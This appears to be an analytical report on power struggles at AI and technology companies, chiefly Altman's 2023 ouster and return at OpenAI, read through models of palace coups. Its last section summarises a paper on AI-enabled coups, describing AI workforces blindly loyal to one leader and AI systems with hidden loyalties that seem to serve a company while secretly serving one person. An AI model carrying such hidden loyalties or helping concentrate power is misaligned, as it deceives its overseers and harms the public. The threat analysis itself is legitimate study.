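Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. She had also told Sutskever that the startup incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. She was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and Sutskever didn't ask Lightcap about it. Murati had also said that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman, and Sutskever didn't check this with Brockman. When asked why not, Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him.

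The memo's reliance on secondhand evidence mattered most on a question of safety. It accused Altman of lying to Murati about what the company's lawyer, Jason Kwon, thought about a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, but Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. By 2025 Sutskever could not say whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed one. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

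The memo named several people whom the directors might want to question, but Sutskever didn't know whether they had done so. The directors were less able to check information than a politburo whose members run their own ministries and can compare figures. The board met a few times a year, at least one director lived in another city part of the time, and they could not ask around the office without revealing what they were considering.

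But the case against Altman did not depend entirely on Murati. McCauley agreed under questioning that six incidents had influenced the decision. They were the delay over a safety expert, the claim about the three GPT-4 changes, the test in India, the release of ChatGPT, the remark about Toner that Altman attributed to McCauley, and his account of the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo. The directors had taken part in the first incident. They knew that nobody had told them about ChatGPT, and McCauley knew what she had said about Toner. She mentioned screenshots only for the legal advice. Sutskever and Murati seem to have persuaded directors who were already suspicious.

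Murati drew a different conclusion from the same facts. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a written list of complaints she gave Altman in September 2022 about constant panic, changing priorities and his habit of going around her. She testified that her concerns were entirely about management. According to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*, she called Altman deceptive at times but wanted him to remain chief executive. The directors' most important witness was therefore cooperating with them without supporting their plan to remove Altman, which fits Kaire's argument that allies with different interests struggle to act together.

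### From the vote to the return

On 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They announced the change the next day and removed Brockman from the board. Brockman resigned from the company within hours. The directors explained only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" (reprinted in The Verge, 2026).

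On Saturday the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, but he did not know which side had approached the other first. He joined a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who run Anthropic. He was very unhappy about the idea, while the other directors were much more open to it. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

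A merger on those terms would have gone well beyond a palace coup, because it would have put a competitor's leaders in charge of the company. The directors were considering it within a day of dismissing Altman.

The directors also negotiated with Altman over the weekend, and he believed they wanted him back. On Sunday they announced that they stood firmly by their decision. Murati refused to sign the statement. By then she had tried to rehire Altman, so the directors replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

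Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages between early Sunday evening and Monday morning. When he asked whether things were going well, she replied that they were going very badly. She told him the directors wanted a new chief executive in place that night and would not let him join their meeting. She hoped Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could help undo the decision.

Nadella offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI employees who wanted to follow them. On Monday, staff sent the board a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed, and Murati's name came first. Sutskever, who also signed, testified that he changed sides because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed" if Altman did not return.

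Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return with a new board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. D'Angelo kept his seat, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

### Why the decision did not hold

Sutskever did not expect the staff to feel strongly either way about Altman's departure. He had shown the memo to nobody at OpenAI except, probably, Murati. Because the directors needed secrecy, they could not find out how the staff would react or prepare anyone. Like Khrushchev's opponents in 1957, they won the vote in a small body but lacked the support of the people who had to carry out the decision.

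Singh's account of coups closely fits the days that followed. Murati was best able to make the dismissal look final. Toner said that Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow", without realising "that she was the wind". According to Toner, Murati did not want to serve unless the board made its decision look legitimate, which Toner thought only Murati could do.

Altman's supporters were much better than the directors at making their strength visible. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been an "evil coup". Hundreds of employees posted hearts online to show they wanted Altman back, and each could see how many others had done the same. The directors appointed two chief executives in three days and negotiated with Altman after dismissing him, which made them look likely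 to lose.

The theory of palace coups is less useful for explaining why so many staff threatened to leave. A garrison commander who backs the losing side may go to prison, but an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter risked very little, particularly after Nadella's offer. The table uses invented numbers for what each choice is worth to one employee.

| | Most colleagues stay | Most colleagues leave |
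|---|---|---|
| She stays | 8 | 1 |
| She leaves for Microsoft | 7 | 7 |

If she puts the probability that most of her colleagues will leave at *p*, staying is worth 8(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 8 − 7*p*. She does better to leave once *p* is above one in seven, or about 14%. If Microsoft had made no offer and leaving had been worth only 3, she would have left only if *p* was above 71%. An outside backer can therefore make an implausible threat to leave credible without changing anyone's opinion of the leader.

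Employees also had a large financial stake in the company. While Microsoft was discussing how to take on OpenAI's staff, Lightcap estimated that paying them for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's. The lower figure averages over $30 million per employee, although a few early employees probably held much of it. At the time, OpenAI was also arranging for staff to sell some of their shares to investors at a company valuation of about $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale at risk, because the company would not have been worth as much without its leader or most of its researchers.

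This gave nearly everyone the same financial reason to want Altman back, whether or not they admired him. It does not prove that money decided the matter, because employees who were loyal to Altman or thought the directors had behaved badly would have signed the letter anyway. Signing was also easier than resigning, so the number who signed is probably higher than the number who would have gone to Microsoft.

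Sutskever's shares are a weak explanation for his change of mind. They were worth about $4 billion in November 2023, and he voted to dismiss Altman anyway. He testified that he wasn't worried that weekend about losing them. He had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and at first did not know about Microsoft's plan, so he probably had not considered that his vote could make the shares worthless. His stated reason for changing his mind, that the company was about to collapse, matches what Murati said she feared.

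Poor communication made the directors' position worse. Murati pressed them for a fuller justification, and the staff complained in their letter about how the board had handled the dismissal. But describing the directors' best recent evidence could have exposed Murati as its source, and Toner found her "totally uninterested" in telling her own team about her part. A detailed explanation would probably have won the directors some defenders, but it seems less likely that it would have persuaded most of the staff to give up a large share sale for a chief executive they had never met.

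### Why the directors gave in

The other directors still had a majority after Sutskever changed his mind. Altman and Brockman were off the board, which left four members, so D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley could have outvoted him three to one. They could have kept Shear in office and let the staff leave.

Some of OpenAI's directors seem to have considered letting the company collapse. Murati told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, which would be inconsistent with its mission, and Toner answered that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. An ordinary company's directors could hardly have taken that position, but OpenAI's nonprofit existed to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and its directors might have concluded that a badly led OpenAI was worse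 than none. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but he was certain that these did not qualify.

But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, Altman would have gone on building AI there, and Microsoft's board had no such mission. The directors' threat to let OpenAI fail was therefore weak even if one accepted Toner's principle. A merger with Anthropic might have given them other people to run the company, which may be why it interested them.

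According to California Insider, Altman later said on a podcast that the board could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure.

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board and little formal power over the decision. Zilis recalled Nadella saying at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she found terrifying. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use its technology, so it was one of very few companies that could have put Altman's team back to work quickly. Nobody tested whether it could have absorbed more than 700 people without losing many to competitors. Murati feared such losses and asked Nadella for a public statement of support so that researchers would not go to Google or Musk.

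### The new board

Altman testified that he would return only if a stable new board that "would work with me" replaced the old directors, The Mendocino Voice reported. A leader who can set conditions for the people who will supervise him has gained power over them. This resembles Hermalin and Weisbach's model, in which directors give up some independence to keep a chief executive they can't easily replace. OpenAI's case differed in that the bargaining took days and the staff had just shown how hard Altman was to replace.

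McCauley doubted that Taylor could judge Altman impartially. Altman had proposed Taylor as a director earlier in 2023, and McCauley recalled that Taylor had raised his long connection with Altman as a possible conflict of interest when D'Angelo interviewed him. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors had less experience with safety than the ones they replaced.

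Like many rulers who survive a coup, Altman came out stronger, since three of the four people who had voted against him lost their seats. But the fourth, D'Angelo, whom Altman had tried to remove that April, stayed on the board. Altman had no seat on the new board until March 2024, and its first important act was to hire outside lawyers to investigate.

Altman's main internal critics left gradually. Sutskever resigned in May 2024, saying he had a new idea that suited a new company, and Murati left that September. Sutskever kept his shares, which have since risen in value. Their departures were far gentler than a purge, but they removed the two people who had given the old directors most of their recent information.

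A future board may hesitate to repeat the attempt, much as officers do after a failed coup in Little's model. But the lesson of 2023 may already be out of date, because the staff's support for Altman depended partly on a share sale and an offer from Microsoft that were specific to that week.

### The dispute over Altman's honesty

The former directors testified that Altman's conduct justified his removal. In *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report that Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern in his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. McCauley said the directors doubted they could trust what he told them. In *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, Atkins (2026) reports a former director's testimony that Altman's deception had spread through the company. Murati complained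 that he told different people opposite things.

Altman rejected this, telling the jury that he was honest and trustworthy. He attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes him as calling it an "incredible betrayal". Taylor, the board's chairman since 2023, testified that Altman has been forthright with the board.

The law firm WilmerHale conducted the outside review, and OpenAI published a summary of its conclusions in March 2024. The lawyers found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They traced the dismissal to a loss of trust between him and the directors rather than to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. They also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.

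That criticism is consistent with Sutskever's testimony about how little he had checked. The finding about safety is harder to reconcile with McCauley's list, in which three of the six incidents involved safety reviews. The finding and the list could both be right if the directors cared less about the models than about whether Altman was telling them the truth. OpenAI never published the full report. Zilis said this troubled her more than anything else about the affair, because the public did not learn what the investigators had found.

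Four witnesses described Altman as misleading, but their accounts are not fully independent, because much of what Sutskever knew came from Murati. Toner and McCauley could draw on their own dealings with him. Taylor's testimony covers a later period, when Altman had a strong reason to be careful with his board, so it could be accurate without contradicting the other accounts. The evidence that Altman kept the old directors poorly informed is fairly strong, but the evidence that he meant to deceive them is weaker, because the best examples depend on conversations that few people heard.

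On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI found that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose (Fortune, 2026), and they were not asked to decide whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

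## Other struggles for control at AI and technology companies

Musk's lawsuit exposed the details of Altman's removal, but it was about an older dispute at OpenAI. In 2017 Musk and his co-founders tried and failed to agree on who would control the company. Their emails describe the commitment problem unusually plainly.

### Musk and OpenAI's founders, 2017–2018

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that depended heavily on Musk's donations. By the summer of 2017 its founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and they agreed with Musk to set up a for-profit company. They then negotiated for about six weeks over who would control it. OpenAI (2024) published many of the messages from these negotiations, but it selected them while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit.

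Musk wanted to be chief executive. Shivon Zilis, then his go-between with OpenAI, told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60% of the shares. In an email of 13 September, Musk proposed that he would appoint four directors and that Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 members. On a board of 16, his four seats would carry a quarter of the votes.

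The same email also required all but one of the existing directors to approve any new one, which made that promise hard to rely on. On a board of seven, any two directors could therefore block a new member, and Musk would have appointed four of the seven. He would lose his majority once the board had eight members, but it could not grow to eight unless his appointees agreed. He may have intended to let it grow, but the proposal did not require him to.

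On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman replied in an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from the court record. They worried that Musk would keep absolute control "despite current intent to the contrary". They also disagreed with his claim that their ability to leave was their greatest power, because once the company was on track to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, the company would be much more important than any individual.

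To illustrate their reasoning with invented numbers, suppose a young company is worth 100 to its leader with a certain researcher and 40 without him. The leader will concede up to 60 to keep him. If the company later becomes worth 1,000 and losing the researcher would reduce its value by only 30, the leader will concede at most 30, although the company is ten times as valuable.

Later events at OpenAI suggest that they were right about individuals but wrong about large groups. The company kept growing after Sutskever resigned in 2024. But more than 700 employees brought Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave together, as Fortune (2023) concluded.

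Musk had a commitment problem of his own, because the founders could take his donations and then leave to start a company without him. Within minutes of their email, he replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a startup. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Zilis told Sutskever and Brockman in October that they would have to give Musk two more board seats, agree not to quit for some time and sign a non-solicitation agreement. They never accepted, partly because the agreement would have bound them while leaving him free to start a competitor.

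A few weeks later, by OpenAI's account, Musk began pressing the founders to merge OpenAI into Tesla. They did not want to, and he seemed likely to build a competitor there anyway, so by early November they were privately considering removing him from the board. "The true answer is that we want him out," Brockman wrote in his notes. He also wrote that Sutskever felt removing Musk would be morally wrong, and that he himself thought it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk. OpenAI says they held back for moral reasons. The notes are better evidence for that than the company's later account, because Brockman wrote them for himself. But he also wrote about practical worries. He was unsure that things would end well if Musk started a competitor, and he recorded Musk's remark that he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash.

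The founders never agreed to the merger. At the end of January 2018 Musk told them that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google without drastic action, and he left the board in February. Legum (2026), in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, reports that Musk cited a conflict with his role at Tesla, which was also developing AI. Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* attributes his departure to his failure to get either the merger or a for-profit company that he would lead. Both reasons could be true, since losing the argument at OpenAI would have given Musk more reason to build AI at Tesla.

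Neither side could force the other to accept its terms. Musk could withdraw his money but couldn't make the researchers work for him, and the researchers could keep OpenAI only if somebody else paid for it. They created a for-profit arm in 2019 and raised the money elsewhere, much of it from Microsoft. In the suit he lost in 2026, Musk asked a court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, which he could no longer do from inside OpenAI.

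Musk's departure also changed the balance among the people who stayed. "Honest Thoughts" had described Altman as a "genuine counterbalance" to Musk. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* notes that it also questioned why Altman wanted to be chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman wrote that his stated reasons had changed and that they could not fully trust his judgement. Musk was the more powerful of the two men they distrusted, but he was also the person best able to restrain Altman. Six years later Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, and Brockman resigned in protest.

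### The founding of Anthropic, 2020–2021

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving along with several colleagues. In 2021 he, his sister Daniela and others from OpenAI founded Anthropic. Amodei did not sit on OpenAI's board, so he had no vote to use against Altman, who had become chief executive in 2019.

In a 2024 podcast interview, Amodei denied the common story that the group left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people one trusts and pursue one's own. This is close to Hirschman's point that people with a good way out have less reason to fight for change. But Amodei has since built a successful competitor, so he has reason to describe the departure this way.

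The Anthropic group could leave OpenAI and start a rival because its members took their knowledge with them and investors were willing to pay for the computers. A dictator's unhappy allies rarely have this option, because they can't take their officers abroad and found a rival state. The departure probably made Altman safer by removing several senior people who disagreed with him. But it also created the company whose leaders his opponents on the board considered putting in charge of OpenAI in 2023.

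### Leaders who lost their co-founders

Musk started xAI in 2023 with eleven co-founders. By mid-February 2026 at least six had left, three of them in the first six weeks of that year. Their public explanations included illness and a plan to start an investment firm. After a reorganisation that February, Musk said the company had parted ways with some people, so outsiders cannot easily tell which departures were voluntary.

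The founders' 2017 prediction fits xAI better than OpenAI. The departures from xAI were gradual, each could look like a private decision, and none threatened Musk's control of the company's votes and money. Six co-founders might have done serious damage if they had announced together that they would leave unless he stepped aside, but no director could have accepted their terms without his consent.

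Mira Murati leads Thinking Machines Lab, a startup she co-founded after leaving OpenAI. On 14 January 2026, she announced that Barret Zoph, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, was no longer with the company. The same day, OpenAI announced that it was hiring Zoph, along with co-founder Luke Metz and their colleague Sam Schoenholz. The two companies' accounts differ on whether Murati pushed Zoph out or he was already leaving.

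Murati kept control but lost at least three senior people in a day in the episode. A ruler who purges a general worries that he will return with troops, while a startup's leader has more reason to worry that an ousted colleague will quickly join a competitor and that others will follow. Competing employers therefore make a purge more damaging for the leader.

### Automattic, September 2026

Boards have also tried to remove leaders at technology companies that don't build frontier models. Automattic owns WordPress.com and the social network Tumblr, and its founder, Matt Mullenweg, is chairman and chief executive. On 9 September 2026 its six-member board voted to put him on paid leave. Slashdot's *Automattic's Board Forces CEO Matt Mullenweg Into Leave of Absence* (2026) reports that the chief financial officer, Mark Davies, became interim chief executive.

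*Automattic CEO Matt Mullenweg Put on 'Leave of Absence'* (Cole, 2026) reports that Mullenweg broke the news to employees himself. He alleged that directors had "conspired" behind his back. *Inside the 33-hour failed boardroom coup to overthrow Wordpress founder Matt Mullenweg* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes his message, in which he accuses Davies of plotting with three directors. Many of the directors had mentored Mullenweg for years, and none has explained the vote publicly.

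Mullenweg was back in control 33 hours after the vote. The three directors, Davies and the chief legal officer had left. Mullenweg told employees that the board was in agreement again, according to Slashdot's *Automattic's Matt Mullenweg Claims He's Back 'In Control'* (2026). By that Saturday the company had confirmed him in both posts, but it explained neither his leave nor his return (Dina, 2026, *Automattic says Mullenweg is CEO again after three days*). Later that month he named a new board and told staff that the next six months would determine the company's next 20 years (Dina, 2026, *Automattic names a new board after failed attempt to oust Mullenweg*).

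How Mullenweg reversed the vote is unknown. A person familiar with BlackRock's investment in Automattic told Roytburg that BlackRock had learned of the leave from news reports and did not understand how Mullenweg had undone it. He may control enough votes to replace directors, as Zuckerberg does at Meta, which would explain both the speed of the reversal and the departures. But his opponents could also have backed down under some other pressure. The vote count is also unclear. Mullenweg named only three of the six directors as his opponents, so either a fourth sided with them or someone didn't vote.

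The motive is also uncertain. Automattic has been fighting WP Engine, a company that hosts WordPress sites, in court since October 2024. WP Engine accuses Automattic and Mullenweg of attempted extortion and antitrust violations, and Automattic accuses WP Engine of trademark infringement. WP Engine also asked the judge to punish Mullenweg for alleged bad faith, including what it called the implausible loss of devices that held messages it wanted as evidence. In October the judge said he was leaning towards refusing, but he also said that Automattic's former lawyers had exaggerated their efforts to preserve the messages. There is no public evidence that the litigation prompted the vote, though directors might reasonably have worried about it.

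Roytburg links the departure of 159 employees to the dispute and to colleagues' disagreement with Mullenweg's strategy. Those employees would have been the board's most likely supporters.

### Nvidia, November 2026

Nvidia dominates the market for the chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Its co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in the second week of November 2026, and the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, took over. Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, writes that Huang resigned after reports of several affairs, including one with a woman whom US intelligence suspected of being a Chinese asset. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that month that the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a spy.

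Huang then said publicly that he would be "honored" to return if the company asked. The chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors on an earnings call that the board did not intend to bring him back. Days later, on 23 November, the board voted unanimously to reinstate him.

In between, Nvidia's shares had fallen sharply, and President Donald Trump had called for Huang's return, most recently the night before the announcement. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that the shares opened 33% higher on the news, at $165.57. That implies a price of about $124 beforehand, roughly 48% below the previous month's record of $239.24.

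A falling share price can work like the protests in Casper and Tyson's model, because every director sees it and knows that the other directors and the shareholders see it too. Current and former staff, investors and Musk also showed their support for Huang publicly by signing or backing a petition, and the investor Paul Graham wrote that everyone in tech except the board thought the board had made a huge mistake.

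The government's part is harder to assess. Trump, who has an obvious interest in taking credit, told CNBC that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do". He would not say whether he had called into the board meeting, but said he was "basically" represented there. Nvidia was more restrained. It said the board had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and was therefore confident that Huang posed no national security risk.

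That statement allows an innocent explanation. The directors could not find out for themselves whether the affair had given China access to anything sensitive. If they had refused Huang because of that uncertainty, an assurance from the government was a good reason to change their minds. But the government also regulates Nvidia's sales in China, so the directors may have thought it unwise to disappoint the president, whatever they believed about the risk. The public record doesn't show whether anyone made a threat or a promise. Trump said both that the administration had reassured Nvidia and that the board had done what the administration wanted, so his remarks support either explanation.

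The jump in the share price is also inconclusive, because investors learned at the same moment that Huang was back and that the administration did not regard him as a danger, both of which were good news for Nvidia. Congressional committees, the Justice Department and the company were still investigating matters connected with the affair or with suspected diversion of Nvidia's chips to China. CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* (2026) quoted a governance expert who said that rehiring him showed a "lack of courage".

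This is more like a palace dispute settled by a foreign patron than one settled by the ruler's own allies. The US government dealt with the directors and offered the staff nothing, whereas Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff in 2023.

### Staff who limited a leader without removing him

In 2026, OpenAI employees criticised a political donation by the company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation. The couple had given $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC, or political spending group, that supports pro-AI candidates for Congress. The group said that they would give another $25 million in 2026. Brockman described the donation as personal.

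In June OpenAI published a statement that no outside political group spoke for it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, had shown employees a preview on 1 June, according to internal messages reported by Lovely (2026) in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. Ten days after the statement, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff that he felt terrible about the distraction the group had caused and had "no plans to donate more at this time". He did not announce this publicly, and it became widely known only when The New York Times reported it at the end of September, according to Stan (2026) in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

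The evidence that staff pressure changed his mind is fairly good but not conclusive. His own message cited the effect on colleagues as a reason for regret. But he was already late with the money before the June statement, since the super PAC had expected it in the first quarter, and in May he had said that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. The Guardrails Alliance, a competing super PAC, credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, but it has an interest in that explanation.

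A group of employees later said they would give a total of more than $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance. The payment Brockman withheld was up to 125 times as large, so their complaints to him had probably affected the campaign more than their donations would. But Leading the Future still had $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Brockman kept his job.

This is closer to ordinary power-sharing than to a coup. Brockman conceded one decision, and neither side tested what would happen if staff tried to remove him. He also told colleagues privately, which let him retreat without a public defeat. Allies in an autocracy would often prefer to restrain a ruler this way, but the ruler could withdraw the concession once they had dispersed. Brockman can change his mind too, since he wrote only that he had no plans to give more "at this time".

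### What decided each case

| Case | Who moved | Formal outcome | Final outcome | Deciding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2017–18 | Musk sought control | Founders refused his terms | Musk left | Founders' willingness to do without his money |
| OpenAI, 2020–21 | Dario Amodei's group | Members resigned | They founded Anthropic | Portable skills and willing investors |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Four directors | Board dismissed Altman | Altman returned and three of the four left the board | Staff's threat to leave, with Microsoft's backing |
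| xAI, to February 2026 | Co-founders, and perhaps Musk | At least six of eleven left | Musk kept control | Musk's votes and money |
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2026 | Murati, though accounts differ | Zoph left | He and two colleagues joined OpenAI | Murati's authority, then OpenAI's job offers |
| Automattic, 2026 | At least three directors | Board put Mullenweg on leave | He returned in 33 hours and three directors left | Unknown |
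| Nvidia, 2026 | Huang resigned, then sought to return | Board refused him | Board reinstated him | Investors and the US government, in unknown proportions |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Employees | None | Brockman withheld $25 million | Probably staff pressure |

In all three cases in which a board removed a leader or refused to have him back, he soon returned. These cases are famous because the leaders came back, so they don't show that technology companies' boards are unable to remove a leader permanently. When a board persuades a chief executive to resign and he stays away, the company usually thanks him for his service in its announcement, and few people read about it a month later.

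Suppose boards remove 100 leaders and ten return. If journalists investigate nine of the ten reversals but only one in 20 of the other 90 cases, about two thirds of the well-known removals will be ones that failed, although the true failure rate is 10%. These numbers are invented, but the bias must make failure look more common than it is, and eight chosen cases cannot correct it.

Removals below the top job attract even less notice. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reports that in August 2026 Brockman phoned Denise Dresser, who had been OpenAI's chief revenue officer for eight months, to tell her that her time there was coming to an end. He had given way to the staff over the super PAC two months earlier, but he evidently still had authority over other executives.

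Abandoned plans are the hardest to count. OpenAI's founders seriously considered removing Musk in November 2017 but decided against it. The public knows this only because Musk sued them years later and his lawyers obtained Brockman's private notes.

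## What changes when AI replaces the people a leader depends on

Even at the height of his power, Stalin made the important decisions with four to eight colleagues, and he needed many more people to run the ministries, the army and the police. Every model of palace coups assumes that a ruler needs other people to govern, which lets his allies demand a share of power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that AI could remove that need. They worry mainly about someone seizing a country, but much of their argument concerns the chief executives and staff of AI companies.

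### Three risk factors

Davidson and his co-authors consider AI systems that outperform the best human experts at planning, weapons research and hacking, and that a company could run in millions of copies. Such systems were well beyond the AI of April 2025, when the paper came out. Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways they would make it easier for a few people to take power.

One risk is an AI workforce that is loyal to a single leader. A human employee can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company trains AI engineers to follow any legal instruction. Some of the human engineers ask for ethical limits too, but management rejects them, arguing that they would harm productivity. Nobody in the scenario is planning to seize power at that point. According to the paper, blind loyalty is unlikely by default because many people will insist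 that AI systems obey the law, but leaders are likely to push for it, especially in a crisis.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve a company or government while really serving one person. In 2025, building such a system would have taken a lot of technical work, which would have been very difficult to hide from colleagues. A company that automates its research loses many of the people who might notice.

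The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Few companies can afford to develop them, and those companies may restrict the most dangerous ones to a handful of executives and officials. Everyone else might not know how capable the systems are.

AI workers loyal to a leader would weaken his allies' threat to remove him, and hidden loyalties in AI systems would make it much harder for the allies to monitor him. Exclusive access to more capable AI would do both, since the allies would have weaker tools than the leader and know less about what he could do with his.

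### When power moves from the staff to the leader

The shares of power in Boix and Svolik's model can illustrate the argument. Suppose a company's leader holds 20% of the power and needs 50% to run it. His staff hold 60%, and directors, investors and suppliers hold the other 20%. He needs allies who hold at least 30%, and they can bargain with him. If automation moves 35 percentage points from the staff to the leader, he holds 55% and no longer needs allies.

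Allies can lose the ability to threaten the leader before the leader stops needing them, as Boix and Svolik's model also implies. If running the company took 60%, a shift of slightly more than 20 points would be enough.

In Svolik's model, allies let power grabs pass because each one might have an innocent explanation. Automation nearly always has one, since it makes a company more productive. The staff also do much of the automating themselves. A manager who gives a departing colleague's work to AI agents is probably not thinking about the balance of power between the staff and the chief executive.

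Automation could also help people who want to remove the leader. A plot is easier to keep secret if it needs fewer people, and executives who controlled most of the company's AI agents might need very few human accomplices. The advantage goes to whoever controls the agents, which will often, but not always, be the leader.

### How far automation has gone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

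Better agents may explain only part of the rise. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks also changed, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate.

The 46% is a share of the tasks people gave to agents, and OpenAI's researchers do plenty of work they don't delegate. If delegated tasks made up 30% of all research work (an invented figure), agents would be doing about 14% of it unaided.

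Even a much higher figure would not show that power had moved to Sam Altman. The researchers choose the tasks and direct the agents, so an agent that finishes a researcher's task may make her more important to the company. An earlier instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, reports that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Power would move to Altman only if he could direct the agents without the researchers, and OpenAI's figures don't measure that.

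Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development led by its model, Claude. That share was about 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, while people were still better at choosing which problems to work on and which results to trust.

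Lawyers, whose advice a board may need in a dispute with its chief executive, are also using AI much more. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as much. These figures measure only how much people use AI, and a company whose lawyers use it constantly may still need all of them.

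On this evidence, the leaders of both companies still depend heavily on their staff, particularly for judgement. That dependence may not last long if Claude's share of the work can go from under 1% to 26% in six months.

### What a threat to resign would be worth

In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees helped get Altman reinstated by threatening to leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company was worth 100 with its staff and 10 without them. A board that believed the threat and cared about the company's value would have conceded anything worth up to 90. If agents could keep the products running and continue some of the research, so that the company was worth 70 without its staff, the board would concede only up to 30. If agents could do nearly everything, that limit might fall to 3, even if every employee threatened to leave.

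Employees' leverage over the leader probably won't decline steadily. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks. If the whole company has to wait for 50 people who do what AI agents can't, those 50 could make a threat that used to take 700, and they would find it easier to agree on one. But the leader could also buy them off more cheaply, since paying 50 people $20 million each to stay costs $1 billion, against $14 billion for 700. A half-automated company might therefore look more like a politburo than OpenAI did in 2023, with a few indispensable people around the leader and a large staff with little say.

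OpenAI's staff already value the agents highly. The Rundown AI reports that in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, and losing 40% of a team is very different from losing all of it, so the answers are weak evidence about how OpenAI would cope with a mass resignation.

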